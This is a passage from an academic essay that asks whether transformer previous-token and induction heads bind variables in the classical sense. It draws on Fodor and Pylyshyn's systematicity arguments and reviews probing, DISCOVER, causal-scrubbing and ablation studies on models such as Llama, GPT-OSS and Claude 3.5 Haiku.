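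*Wa*'s effect is not fully independent, though. Models usually rescale the stream vector before each head reads it, so the size of *Wa*'s contribution depends partly on *b*. The softmax then makes its effect on attention depend on the scores at other positions. In the classical machine, by contrast, Q makes no difference to the P that the machine writes. *Wa* could still have a causal role, but these dependencies mean that an experiment has to establish it by changing *Wa* while holding the rest of the vector fixed.

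### What a classicist can still deny

Even if such experiments succeed and later heads respond to the earlier token as such, a classicist can still object that being next to a word is not the same as being grammatically related to it. In "John loves the girl", only one of the three neighbouring pairs, "the girl", is a phrase.

McClelland and Kawamoto similarly suggested that a parser might only need to output phrases in a way that captured their local context. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with sentences whose grammar isn't local. In one of them, the opening word "what" is the object of "read", which comes 17 words later, and a record of neighbouring words cannot supply that link. Readers still understand the question without much trouble.

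This limits what we can explain with the head, but it doesn't show that the head fails to bind. A string is a structure too, and many conventional programs process strings whose parts are related only by order. A classicist can accept "previous token" as a genuine role and still insist that it is the wrong role for explaining how anyone understands "the girl loves John".

According to Tetzlaff, systematic abilities are guaranteed to occur in groups, so that a mind with one ability in a group has the others as a matter of natural law. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that networks can meet this standard, because networks learn from the frequencies in their training. A network might learn to infer A from "A and B" because the two nodes were often active together, yet never learn to infer C from "C and D".

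A transformer's design does not guarantee this either. Each head applies the same OV matrix at every position, but gradient descent can still produce a much less general head, such as the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues describe.

Still, the demand for a guarantee may be too strong even for classical systems. A programmer can give a machine with constituents a special rule that rejects "the girl loves John", so constituents make systematicity easy to achieve without guaranteeing it. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley considers Fodor and McLaughlin's appeal to natural necessity untenable. He also doubts that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if their analysis were right.

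The guarantee matters most to someone explaining why all human minds are systematic. We are asking about a trained head, whose weights no longer change. If its matrix preserves the identity of every token, we can predict how the head will behave on tokens nobody has tried, even if training could have turned out differently. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether the matrix does this, so we have to measure it.

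### Six requirements

The dispute gives us requirements we can test without first deciding what counts as classical. A write that fails any of the first three is probably not variable binding. The last three concern how general the binding is, so a head could fail one of them and still bind one token to one role.

1. The role must have the same code for every filler. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the relation that combines two expressions to be the same for any P and Q. For the head, this means that one matrix should carry the identity of any token to the next position, including tokens that a researcher left out when estimating the matrix.

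2. The model must make and read the binding while it processes a text, with its weights fixed. Shastri and Ajjanagadde required this of any network that understands new sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a related point about memory, which is that a classical machine can use more tape without any change to its program. The head should therefore bind two tokens that never appeared together in training as well as it binds a familiar pair.

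3. The constituent must have effects of its own. This is the second of Fodor and Pylyshyn's defining claims and the core of Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. Replacing *Wa* at B's position with the image of another token, and changing nothing else, should make later parts of the model behave as if that other token had come before B.

4. The same filler must be able to occupy several roles and remain recognisable in each. "John" makes the same contribution as subject and as object, and in "John loves John" it fills both roles at once. The model should be able to match A as a current token with A as a previous token, and it should keep both copies when a token follows itself.

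5. A filled structure must be able to serve as a filler. In "(A&B)&C", the pair A&B occupies a place that a single symbol could also occupy. The slot for the previous token would have to hold a whole pair, such as *b* + *Wa*. A first-layer head cannot do this alone because it reads the stream before its own output enters it, so a later head would have to copy the pair forward in a functionally equivalent way.

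6. The system must be able to pair items arbitrarily and keep the pairs distinct. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which a system must not confuse with any of its rearrangements. For a transformer, the test is whether the previous-token write, or a mechanism that uses it, can link items wherever they appear in the text.

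## Does one role code serve every token?

A transformer's design largely meets the first requirement, that one role code should serve every filler, because a head applies the same OV matrix, *W*, to every token. Because *W* is linear, related tokens also get related codes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vectors for "dogs" and "cats" are the vectors for "dog" and "cat" plus the same plural component, *p*. Changing the previous token from "dog" to "dogs" or from "cat" to "cats" then adds *Wp* to the next position. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so no matrix could give each token a previous-token code unrelated to all the others.

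### What can go wrong in a trained model

A head may attend more to some previous tokens than to others. If its attention weight on the previous token is α, it writes α*Wa*, so the code for A keeps its direction but changes length. The rest of the attention often interferes little with this code. Elhage and colleagues note that heads tend to attend to a default token, such as the start-of-text marker, from which they copy only a small vector.

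But length affects an induction head's attention. Suppose a full match between *a* and *Wa* would add 6 to the attention score, and the previous-token head gives names a weight of 0.9 and other words 0.3. A matching name then adds 5.4 and any other match adds 1.8. With everything else equal, the softmax gives the name about 37 times as much attention. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is an extreme case.

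Most models rescale a vector before a head reads it, which causes a similar problem. Suppose the previous-token write has length 3 and everything else at that position is at right angles to it. If everything else has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the write's share is 0.6. If everything else has length 7.2, the whole vector has length 7.8 and the share falls to 0.38. The same previous token therefore gives a weaker signal with some current tokens than with others, though the signal's direction stays the same. A linear decoder without constant terms would still pick the same token, because the rescaling shrinks all its scores equally.

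The head's input can also contain more than a token's identity. In the first layer it contains little else, but by the fifth layer the vector at "bank" may reflect whether "river" or "savings" came before it, and the head copies that too. The role code is still the same matrix, but the filler is now whatever the model has stored at the previous position. A decoder trained to identify the previous token could therefore fail even though the role code is intact.

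The oldest evidence that the circuit works despite all this comes from random text. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The induction heads in their two-layer model still worked, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, too many for most of them to have appeared in training.

They also used the weights to calculate, for each induction head, how strongly every current token matches the previous-token head's image of every token. The resulting table had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. This is a sign that tokens match their own images, because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the tokens' scores against their own images. But some tokens can still have negative scores. For example, a table for two tokens can have two positive eigenvalues even if one token scores 3 against its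 own image and the other scores −0.5. The eigenvalues are therefore good evidence about the vocabulary as a whole but weak evidence about any particular token.

### Where the previous token fades

Decoders give a more direct view of the code. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe takes the stream vector at one position and layer and scores every token in the vocabulary to predict either the current token, the next one or one of the three before it. The training text was 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed writing.

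On new text from the Pile, the probes' accuracy for the previous token declined gradually from layer to layer, as it did for the current token. But on prompts about subjects such as *Star Wars*, accuracy for both tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject, but not at tokens outside it. The same drop occurred in Wikipedia text at the last tokens of multi-token names and words, such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into four tokens.

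When a subject was only one token long, the probes recovered the previous token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside any subject. So the code for "one back" seems to last when the previous token belongs to a different unit, and to fade quickly when the two tokens together form a name or a word.

Feucht and colleagues doubt that a shortage of names in the probes' training text explains the drop, because the drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. They also found that sequences from the subjects were about as common in that text as other sequences, and that at least half of each kind never appeared there. A probe that can identify the previous token in sequences missing from its training text isn't relying on memorised pairs, so the role code probably doesn't depend much on the current token outside these multi-token units.

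The probes cannot show whether different tokens' codes are related, because each probe has a separate row of weights for every vocabulary token and learns that row from examples of that token. Each token had about 13 examples on average for Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, and about three for Llama 3, which has 128,000. A model that gave every previous token an arbitrary code could do as well on this test as one that used a single matrix.

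Feucht and colleagues suspect that the early layers combine the tokens of a word or name into one representation, overwriting the individual tokens. They searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that showed the same sharp drop. About 45% of the sequences they found with Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of those they found with Llama 3 were. Llama 3's larger vocabulary splits fewer words into multiple tokens, and some of its sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists", but the explanation still fits Llama 2 better.

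*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives this account some causal support. When models receive words split into single characters, they rebuild the usual word-level representations, helped by attention between the characters of a word in the first five layers. Only about a quarter of the words are recoverable in early layers, but removing them there badly hurts performance, while removing words in later layers has little effect. If previous-token heads take part in this assembly, their output at the end of a word may be temporary storage that the model clears once it has built the word.

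However, a probe can fail even when the information is still present. The closest later work, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for the current token instead of the previous one. It finds that a token's identity is easy to decode in the earliest layers, becomes harder, partly recovers in later layers and fades again near the end. Because of that recovery, the dip in the middle may reflect a change of code. If the same is true of the previous token, each layer could have one role code for all tokens, even though the code differed between layers.

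The fading also affects what we can conclude from random tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. Copying nonsense tokens depends on the token-level heads. Disabling those heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Success on random tokens is therefore good evidence about token-by-token copying, but models have another route for meaningful text.

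### Replacing whole vectors with DISCOVER

McCoy and colleagues test for shared codes much more broadly, but their method, DISCOVER, analyses whole representations rather than the previous-token head. The experimenter first chooses a role scheme, which specifies the fillers a vector should contain and the role of each. DISCOVER then learns a vector for each filler, a vector for each role and a linear map, so that the resulting tensor product representation matches the network's vectors as closely as possible. The score is the share of new inputs for which the whole output is still correct when this approximation replaces the original vector.

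McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They used four architectures, including one transformer that had to compress the whole list into a single vector. With two-ended roles, which count a letter's place from both ends of the list, average accuracy after substitution was at least 97% for every architecture and task. Wickelroles always did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 two-ended roles, so accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of adjustable vectors. Giving every letter the same role, as in a bag of words, worked poorly on all three tasks but much better for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

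They then studied seven language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, they took the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence, where information about all the preceding words could have accumulated. They trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the words from this vector. It exactly reconstructed all of the simple sentences, and typically more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the more complex sentences.

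DISCOVER's approximations worked about as well as the real vectors for lists, and better for complex sentences. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy on complex sentences rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues infer that the models have a noisy role-filler structure, and that the approximation removes the noise. But a new network read the vectors, so this experiment doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure.

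For lists, they also tried a predecessor scheme, in which each word's role is the word before it. It did substantially worse than the two-ended scheme, even though it had 301 roles and the two-ended scheme had only 12. This isn't clear evidence against the context-cue view of the previous-token head, because the lists contained commas. In "lion, trouble, kindness", the token before "trouble" is a comma, so a previous-token head would copy the comma and not "lion".

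A more demanding test used only GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and three ways of rewriting a sentence. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors at every layer for every input token except fixed text such as the instructions. GPT-OSS then had to produce the answer itself. The researchers compared five role schemes. The table shows the role each scheme assigns to "spy" in the vector at "helped" in the sentence "The spy helped the poet".

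| Role scheme | Role of "spy" in the vector at "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | present |
| Two-ended, current token only | none |
| Two-ended, all tokens so far | second word, one back |
| Task-specific, current token only | none |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | subject noun, stored at the verb |

The task-specific scheme that included all tokens so far did best on every task. Using this scheme's approximations, GPT-OSS scored at most 2.4 percentage points below its normal accuracy. Schemes that allowed only one token per vector did worse, so each vector seems to hold several bound tokens, as it would if heads had copied earlier tokens into it.

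This result leaves open whether "the token before me" has the same code throughout a sentence, as it would if one head had written it with one matrix. Each role code serves many fillers, but the table shows that the two-ended scheme has several roles for "one back". At "helped", "spy" is the second word and one back. At the next word, "the", "helped" is the third word and one back. DISCOVER learns a separate vector for each of these roles. The task-specific scheme also has many roles for neighbouring words. Roles that only count backwards would require "one back" to have the same code throughout. McCoy and colleagues tried such roles on the letter networks but not on the language models.

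### Moving a word to another role

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, an experimenter should be able to subtract one pair and add another. To change the list Q, M, Z to Q, M, U, McCoy and colleagues subtract DISCOVER's code for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and add its code for "U in third place". They ran 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, which produced the answer for the edited input 90% of the time on average. Edits that replaced a number in an arithmetic problem worked 98% of the time. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

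Moving a word is a stricter test of role codes, because the filler must stay the same while its role changes. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit subtracts "polite" as an adjective describing the object and adds it as an adjective describing the subject. GPT-OSS should then behave as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put the sentence into the present tense, these moves worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for prepositional phrases.

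GPT-OSS uses rotary encoding, so its residual stream has no built-in position vectors for these edits to alter. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure mostly failed.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the word's own position. Replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word worked much less often. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a token's identity mostly at that token's position and spreads information about structure over several positions. So on these tasks, the copies of a token's identity at other positions may matter less than they do when a model repeats random tokens.

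### Unseen pairs

The result closest to the first requirement comes from combinations that McCoy and colleagues withheld from DISCOVER's training. In the letter experiments, for example, DISCOVER never trained on a list with C in third place. To approximate such a list, it had to combine what it had learned about C in other places with what it had learned about third place from other letters.

They compared the results with the best possible score for a network without systematic codes. If a list contains three unseen pairs, such a network can place the other letters correctly but must guess how to arrange the remaining three. There are six arrangements, so it succeeds one time in six. For *n* unseen pairs, the chance is 1/*n*!.

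DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline for all the letter networks except the standard transformer that interleaved lists. It also did so for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also checked DISCOVER on networks they had built with known codes. It handled new pairs well when the network combined roles and fillers systematically, and failed otherwise.

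This is good evidence that language models don't give each pair an unrelated code, but the pairs were new only to DISCOVER and may have appeared many times in the language models' training data. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a network could learn orderly codes for the combinations it was trained on and still have no sensible code for a new one.

A previous-token head avoids this problem if its matrix preserves the differences between tokens. DISCOVER can't test this on a new token, because it has to learn each filler's vector from examples in at least one role.

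### A test on the previous token itself

The Llama probes target the previous token but learn every token separately. DISCOVER does share codes across tokens, but it doesn't isolate the previous-token head. A decoder could target the previous token and share a code across tokens if it produced one vector instead of a score for each token. It would be a single matrix, *D*, trained to turn the stream vector at each position into the ordinary vector of the token before it. The predicted token would be the one in the vocabulary whose vector is closest to *D*'s output.

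Because *D* has no separate weights for any token, a researcher could use it for both of the split-vocabulary tests suggested earlier, holding out half of the previous tokens and half of the current ones. For Llama 2, that would leave 16,000 previous tokens for training, well over the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Together, the two splits distinguish three possibilities.

| How the model encodes the previous token | Known previous token, new current token | New previous token, known current token |
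|---|---|---|
| One matrix for every token | decoder works | decoder works |
| An unrelated code for each previous token | decoder works | decoder fails |
| An unrelated code for each pair | decoder fails | decoder fails |

Ordinary text makes the test too easy, because a decoder can guess "New" from "York" alone. A decoder that reads the stream before any attention head has acted can only guess this way, so its accuracy would serve as a baseline. Random sequences prevent such guesses, but they would not show the losses at the ends of words, so the test needs both kinds of text.

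The test also needs to cover several layers and model families. Suppose the decoder works immediately after the previous-token head but fails ten layers later, only at the ends of words. The model would then have used the same role code for every token and later discarded or recoded some of the stored information. Failure immediately after the head would be much stronger evidence against a shared role code.

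For a first-layer head, a researcher can do part of the test without any text by multiplying every token's vector by the OV matrix and checking which of the resulting vectors are too short or too similar to tell apart. No decoder will reliably recover those tokens at the next position unless another head has copied them there.

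## Is the stored token read and used as a constituent?

The third requirement is that the copy of A stored at B's position has effects of its own. Decoding A from that position shows only that the information is present. A later head can use the copy either by comparing it with something else, as an induction head does, or by returning it as output, as needed to answer "what came before B?"

In the four-dimensional example, the stream after "A B" is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the last two numbers encode the earlier token. When A appears again, an induction head takes the dot product of A's code, (1, 0), with those two numbers, gets a score of 1, and copies B from the first two numbers. A head that retrieves the token before B matches B against the first two numbers and copies the last two to its output, where (1, 0) means A.

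More generally, if this second head has the OV matrix *V*, it copies

*V*(*b* + *Wa*) = *Vb* + *VWa*.

To return A, the second term must raise A's probability, and the first must contribute little so that the model doesn't repeat B. *V* therefore does the job of Smolensky's unbinding vector. An induction head's QK matrix also has to pick A out of the sum, but the comparison produces only a single number. For that purpose, the copy could be different for every token even if the token could not be recovered from it.

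### Scrubbing the induction circuit

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter. Researchers run the network on one text but replace every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with the corresponding activation from another text. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not fall.

In 2022, the method's developers applied it to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads each. They tested the model on tokens after which induction tends to help. Replacing the entire output of the two induction heads with their output on another text raised the model's prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. The developers scored each hypothesis by how much of this gap it recovered.

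In the standard account of the circuit, the induction head's query comes from the current token's own vector, its keys come from the previous-token head, and its values come from the attended token's own vector. The first row of the table shows how much of the gap these three claims recovered, separately and together. The other rows show the results as the researchers revised the account.

| What the induction heads could use from the correct text | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
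|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the standard account allows | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with queries and keys drawing on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, plus the real attention weights of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but treating three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
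| The same, plus whether the previous-token head attends in its typical way | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The 79% for keys is the most relevant result. Apart from the copy of A, everything in those keys, including B's own vector, came from another text, as did the previous-token head's attention weights. With the queries and values intact, the copy of A was still enough to recover most of the gap.

The result for values supports the retrieval-cue view. The model recovered 97% of the gap when the values contained information only about the attended token. These heads therefore used A to find B and passed on almost nothing about A itself.

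The standard account was least accurate for queries. The induction heads also responded to matches longer than one token, so a repeated "XA" could make them attend to B more strongly than a repeated "A" alone. Their queries also depended on three first-layer heads that attend to the current token and its earlier copies.

The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", it attended from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I", and after "a" it sometimes attended two tokens back. It therefore does not always store the token immediately before the current one.

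These exceptions may matter little on average. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a simpler test on similar two-layer models. Removing the previous-token head increased the error, and restoring it with attention fixed exactly one token back undid 99% of the increase. Scrubbing is a harsher test because it uses attention weights from another text, where the exceptions may occur at different positions.

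Scherlis also reported that the previous-token head copies information into a new subspace, and that the induction head's QK matrix copies it back to the usual token code. The query-key match therefore seems to include an unbinding step, although the result is used only to compute the attention score.

### Keys mixed by design

The smeared-key experiment tests whether induction needs a stored token in the residual stream at all. Olsson and colleagues changed the key at each position *j* to

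*s* *k*(*j*) + (1 − *s*) *k*(*j*−1),

where each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1. Besides forming induction heads, one-layer models with these keys gained a sharp improvement in using context that ordinary one-layer models lack. In two-layer models, the improvement came earlier in training than usual.

This design mixes A into the key at B's position, but not into the value or the residual stream there. Both tokens also go through the same key matrix, so only the weights *s* and 1 − *s* distinguish their roles. If *s* were 0.5, a second A would match the first A's position and B's position equally well. A head can avoid this by learning an *s* near zero, but its keys then contain almost nothing except the previous token.

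Induction can therefore develop without anything like a filled slot alongside the current token, so success at induction isn't enough to show that a model binds variables. A one-layer model of this kind also can't return A when asked what came before B, because the value at B's position contains only B.

### Previous-token mixing and the shape of a graph

A dispute over graph tracing raises the question of whether later layers use everything a previous-token head produces. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can learn a map from context. They put 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave the model a random walk in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. As the walk went on, the model got better at predicting valid next words, and its average vectors for the 16 words came to resemble the grid when plotted in two dimensions. Park and colleagues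 concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this helps it perform the task.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the result in Llama 3.1 8B and offered a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be next to it on the grid, so an induction circuit can solve the task by repeating a word that followed the current one before. After about 1,000 tokens, the model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Arditi then removed heads by setting their outputs to zero.

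| Heads removed | Probability on valid next words | Grid shape in the averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | preserved |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

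Accuracy still rose as the context grew when induction heads were removed, but levelled off when previous-token heads were removed. This may be because other heads can partly replace the induction heads, but only if the stored copies exist.

Arditi attributes the grid shape to averaging. The vector for each occurrence of a word contains some information about the previous word, which is always a neighbour, so the word's average vector contains a mixture of information about its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and produced the grid in a single step, by adding to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors.

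But this toy model adds the neighbours' vectors directly, with no OV matrix, and this affects the result. Suppose the original vectors are orthogonal and have length one. After mixing, adjacent words among the four in the middle of the grid have a dot product of 0.5, because each now contains a quarter of the other's original vector. Diagonal words among those four have a dot product of 0.125, from the two neighbours they share.

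If the head instead wrote into directions that ordinary token vectors don't use, adjacent words would have a dot product of zero, while diagonal words would still have one of 0.125. The plot would tend to group words that share neighbours rather than adjacent words. The observed grid therefore suggests that Llama's code for a previous token overlaps with its ordinary code for that token, or that later layers mix the two. Such overlap would make the previous token harder to unbind cleanly.

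If Arditi is right, the stored copies affect the model's predictions but the grid doesn't. The researchers computed the averages over the last 200 positions of the text, but the circuit works with individual positions. Arditi also cites concurrent work by Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found the grid representations largely "inert", since models struggled to use them for later spatial reasoning. This explanation still has gaps. For example, previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

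### Tests in larger models

Two papers from Anthropic look for the match inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) divides the residual stream into features, directions that each tend to represent one recognisable thing. It then breaks attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key.

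In one prompt, "Aunt Sally" appears early, the text ends with another "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally". A small group of heads connects an "Aunt" feature at the first "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". These heads attend back partly because of content, since a first-name feature in the query interacts with a title feature in the key.

Kamath and colleagues then intervened on the heads that carry "Sally" forward (between 3% and 10% of all heads). They removed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys at "Sally" and left the values alone. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, so the match has a causal effect in a large model. But the removed feature is a description of Sally derived at least partly from the word before "Sally", which is what we would expect on the context-cue view.

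Another prompt gives an example closer to the use of a stored token. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appears early and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key. Separately, the features for aunts' and uncles' names also interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues found these interactions by analyzing the attention scores, and they intervened on the aunt-or-uncle feature in the first prompt.

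The match can also depend on just one property of the stored word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the "ee" sound, and the key at the line break contains a feature for coming after that sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

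An arbitrary fingerprint would not allow this, because the fingerprints of two rhyming words would be no more alike than those of any other two words. At least in this head, the stored information preserves some of the earlier word's properties. But the head still returns the attended token, not the word before it.

### Returning the stored token

There is some evidence that models also return what they have stored. Luger and colleagues describe a head that finds the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and copies the label stored there, such as "B", to the output. The label comes shortly before the answer but not always exactly one token before, so this shows that a model can return an earlier item, but not that a previous-token head stored it.

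In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ask models "what came before B?" almost literally. They give a model a string of letters and digits, followed by one character from the string, and ask for that character's left or right neighbour. If the string is "n s 0 w 6 u p 9 v 8" and the character is "u", the left neighbour is "6" and the right is "p". They propose that an "anti-induction" head produces the left neighbour by attending to the earlier "u" and returning the copy of "6" stored there.

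Every Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 model tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, was worse at returning the left neighbour than the right one in strings of up to 50 characters. The gap was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. A theoretical analysis found no difference in difficulty between the two tasks, and a version of GPT-2 trained on left retrieval with strings of up to 100 characters was perfectly accurate on strings of 101 to 200. This suggests that the asymmetry comes from ordinary training text, where continuing a sequence is useful more often than running it backwards.

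To see how models use the stored character, Veitsman and colleagues had them copy strings of random letters, forwards or in reverse. In reverse copying, the model has to follow each letter with the one that came before it in the input. They first ran the model with every head blocked from copying information from one input letter to the next, and saved the keys and values. They then ran it normally, but substituted either the saved keys or the saved values where the model looks back to find the next letter.

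| Where the researchers removed the previous letter | Forward copying | Reverse copying |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | collapses | almost unaffected |
| Values | almost unaffected | collapses |

This happened in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy fell to zero on the affected task and didn't drop on the other, so the damage wasn't general. Forward copying needs the stored information in the keys, where it can only affect how well they match the query, while reverse copying needs it in the values, which are what a head returns.

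This is the best evidence that a model can unbind the earlier token, but it has two gaps. The researchers blocked the flow between neighbouring letters in every head at once, so one group of heads may supply the keys and another the values. And in GPT-2, a head that copies the previous letter also copies its position vector. The values might therefore provide the letter's position, which a later head would use to fetch the letter itself. Removing the values would disrupt that process too.

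### What the two uses imply

Matching is enough to give the stored token a causal role. In the scrubbing experiment, the copy of A directed attention even though the rest of the key came from an unrelated text. This result is hard to reconcile with Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that no process can be sensitive to constituents inside such a vector, unless they deny that A's copy is a constituent. But matching doesn't require a slot whose contents the model can use for other purposes, since the mixed-key models learned induction without one.

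Returning the token is stronger evidence, because the model has to recover which token it was and put it in a form the output layer can use. It also counts against the strict retrieval-cue view, on which later heads never pass *Wa* on as content. If the same copy supports both forward and reverse copying, it is much more like a constituent, which different processes can use for different purposes. However, the evidence comes from strings of random letters, and the models were weaker at retrieving to the left without special training.

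None of these experiments makes the exact change the third requirement describes. They remove the stored information, weaken it or scramble what surrounds it. If the model fails after removal, that shows it needed something in the copy, but not that it read the copy as a particular token. McCoy and colleagues did replace one word's code with another's, and GPT-OSS usually gave the answer that matched the new word, but they edited whole representations rather than what a previous-token head had written.

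If a researcher replaced *Wa* with the image of a third token, C, the model should answer C when asked what came before B. If C appeared later in the text, the model should also become more likely to predict B.

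## Repeated tokens, several roles, nesting and arbitrary pairings

So far we have considered one token in one slot. Programs also keep many variables distinct, nest structures, and link items that are far apart. A previous-token head can contribute to some of this, but only when other heads build on its output.

### Two heads in sequence

Two previous-token heads in sequence can supply the role "two back", as mentioned earlier. To see what else ends up in the stream, suppose the first-layer head has OV matrix *W*₁ and the second-layer head has *W*₂. After the first layer, the stream at position *i* holds

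*t*(*i*) + *W*₁ *t*(*i*−1).

The second head copies from the stream one position back, which already includes what the first head stored there. It therefore adds *W*₂ *t*(*i*−1) + *W*₂*W*₁ *t*(*i*−2), and the stream becomes

*t*(*i*) + (*W*₁ + *W*₂) *t*(*i*−1) + *W*₂*W*₁ *t*(*i*−2).

The last term carries the token two back.

This only works if the second head's matrix reads from the dimensions that the first head's matrix writes to. In the four-dimensional example, the first head copied dimensions 1 and 2 into dimensions 3 and 4. A second head with the same matrix would read dimensions 1 and 2 again, so it would store the previous token again instead of the token two back. The second head has to copy dimensions 3 and 4 into a new pair, 5 and 6. After "A B B", the stream at the last B is then (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), with two numbers each for the current token, the token one back and the token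 two back. A model that gives each role its own dimensions in this way needs another head and more free dimensions for every further role.

Chaining heads also blurs the result. In the earlier illustration, a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the token one back and 0.1 to each of its two neighbours. Two such heads in sequence give 0.66 to the token two back and 0.16 each to the tokens one and three back. With three heads, the intended token is three back and its weight falls to 0.56. As with a single head, a later layer cannot separate the blended tokens.

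These composed, or "virtual", heads contributed little in the very small, two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021. They tested this by freezing the attention weights and running the model several times, each time feeding in the head outputs saved from the previous run, so that information could pass through one more head with each run. They expected composition to matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. They also pointed out that heads can compose relations other than offsets. If one head finds the previous clause and another finds a clause's subject, together they find the subject of the previous clause.

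### A token that occurs more than once

In the text "A B … A C … A", an ideal previous-token head writes *Wa* at the positions of B and C, so the streams there hold *b* + *Wa* and *c* + *Wa*. The model keeps both pairs because each position has its own vector.

The trouble comes at retrieval. The two stored copies of A are identical, so when A appears for the third time, an induction head that relies on them alone gives both positions the same boost. If nothing else separates the positions, each gets about half of the attention. With *V* as the induction head's OV matrix, the head returns

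½(*Vb* + *Vc*),

which makes both B and C more likely. As a prediction about text this is sensible, since both have followed A before. But it isn't how a variable behaves in most programming languages, where reading *x* after "x = 1" and "x = 2" gives 2. To prefer C, the head would need some signal of which position is more recent.

More context can also break the tie. In the text "X A B … Y A C … X A", B and C have the same token one back but different tokens two back. If each matching role adds 3 to the attention score, B scores 6 and C scores 3, so B gets about 95% of their combined attention. A model that has the composed role "two back" could use it here.

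Smolensky and colleagues avoid the problem in their hand-built network by not allowing a symbol to occur twice within the same region of a prompt, a restriction they call provisional. If several positions still match a query equally well, the network takes the leftmost by default, whereas a trained head would blend their values.

### Why chaining gives a list and not a tree

In "A B C", the second of two chained heads adds *W*₂(*b* + *W*₁*a*) to C's position. C's "previous token" slot then holds a pair, B and the token before it, which looks like nesting.

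However, the nesting always has the same shape. Each position holds the current token and a copy of what the previous position held, which includes a copy from the position before that, much like a list built from nested pairs. A tree can group the same words in different ways. In "old men and women", for example, "old" can describe only the men or both the men and the women. Chained previous-token heads respond only to word order, so they would produce the same vectors for both readings.

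Related items in a tree can also be different distances apart in the sentence. In "the program was translated", "program" is one word back from "was". In "the program that my colleague wrote last year was translated", it is seven back. Seven previous-token heads in sequence could carry "program" to "was", but nothing in the result would mark it as the subject, because the word seven back may have a different role in another sentence.

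### Swap, and what induction gets wrong

Smolensky and colleagues give a precise example of where adjacency runs out. In their Swap task, a network sees one completed example of a pattern and has to apply the pattern to new symbols. If "?" marks the start of a question and ":" the start of an answer, one prompt is

? B C V D E : D E V B C ? F G V J K L :

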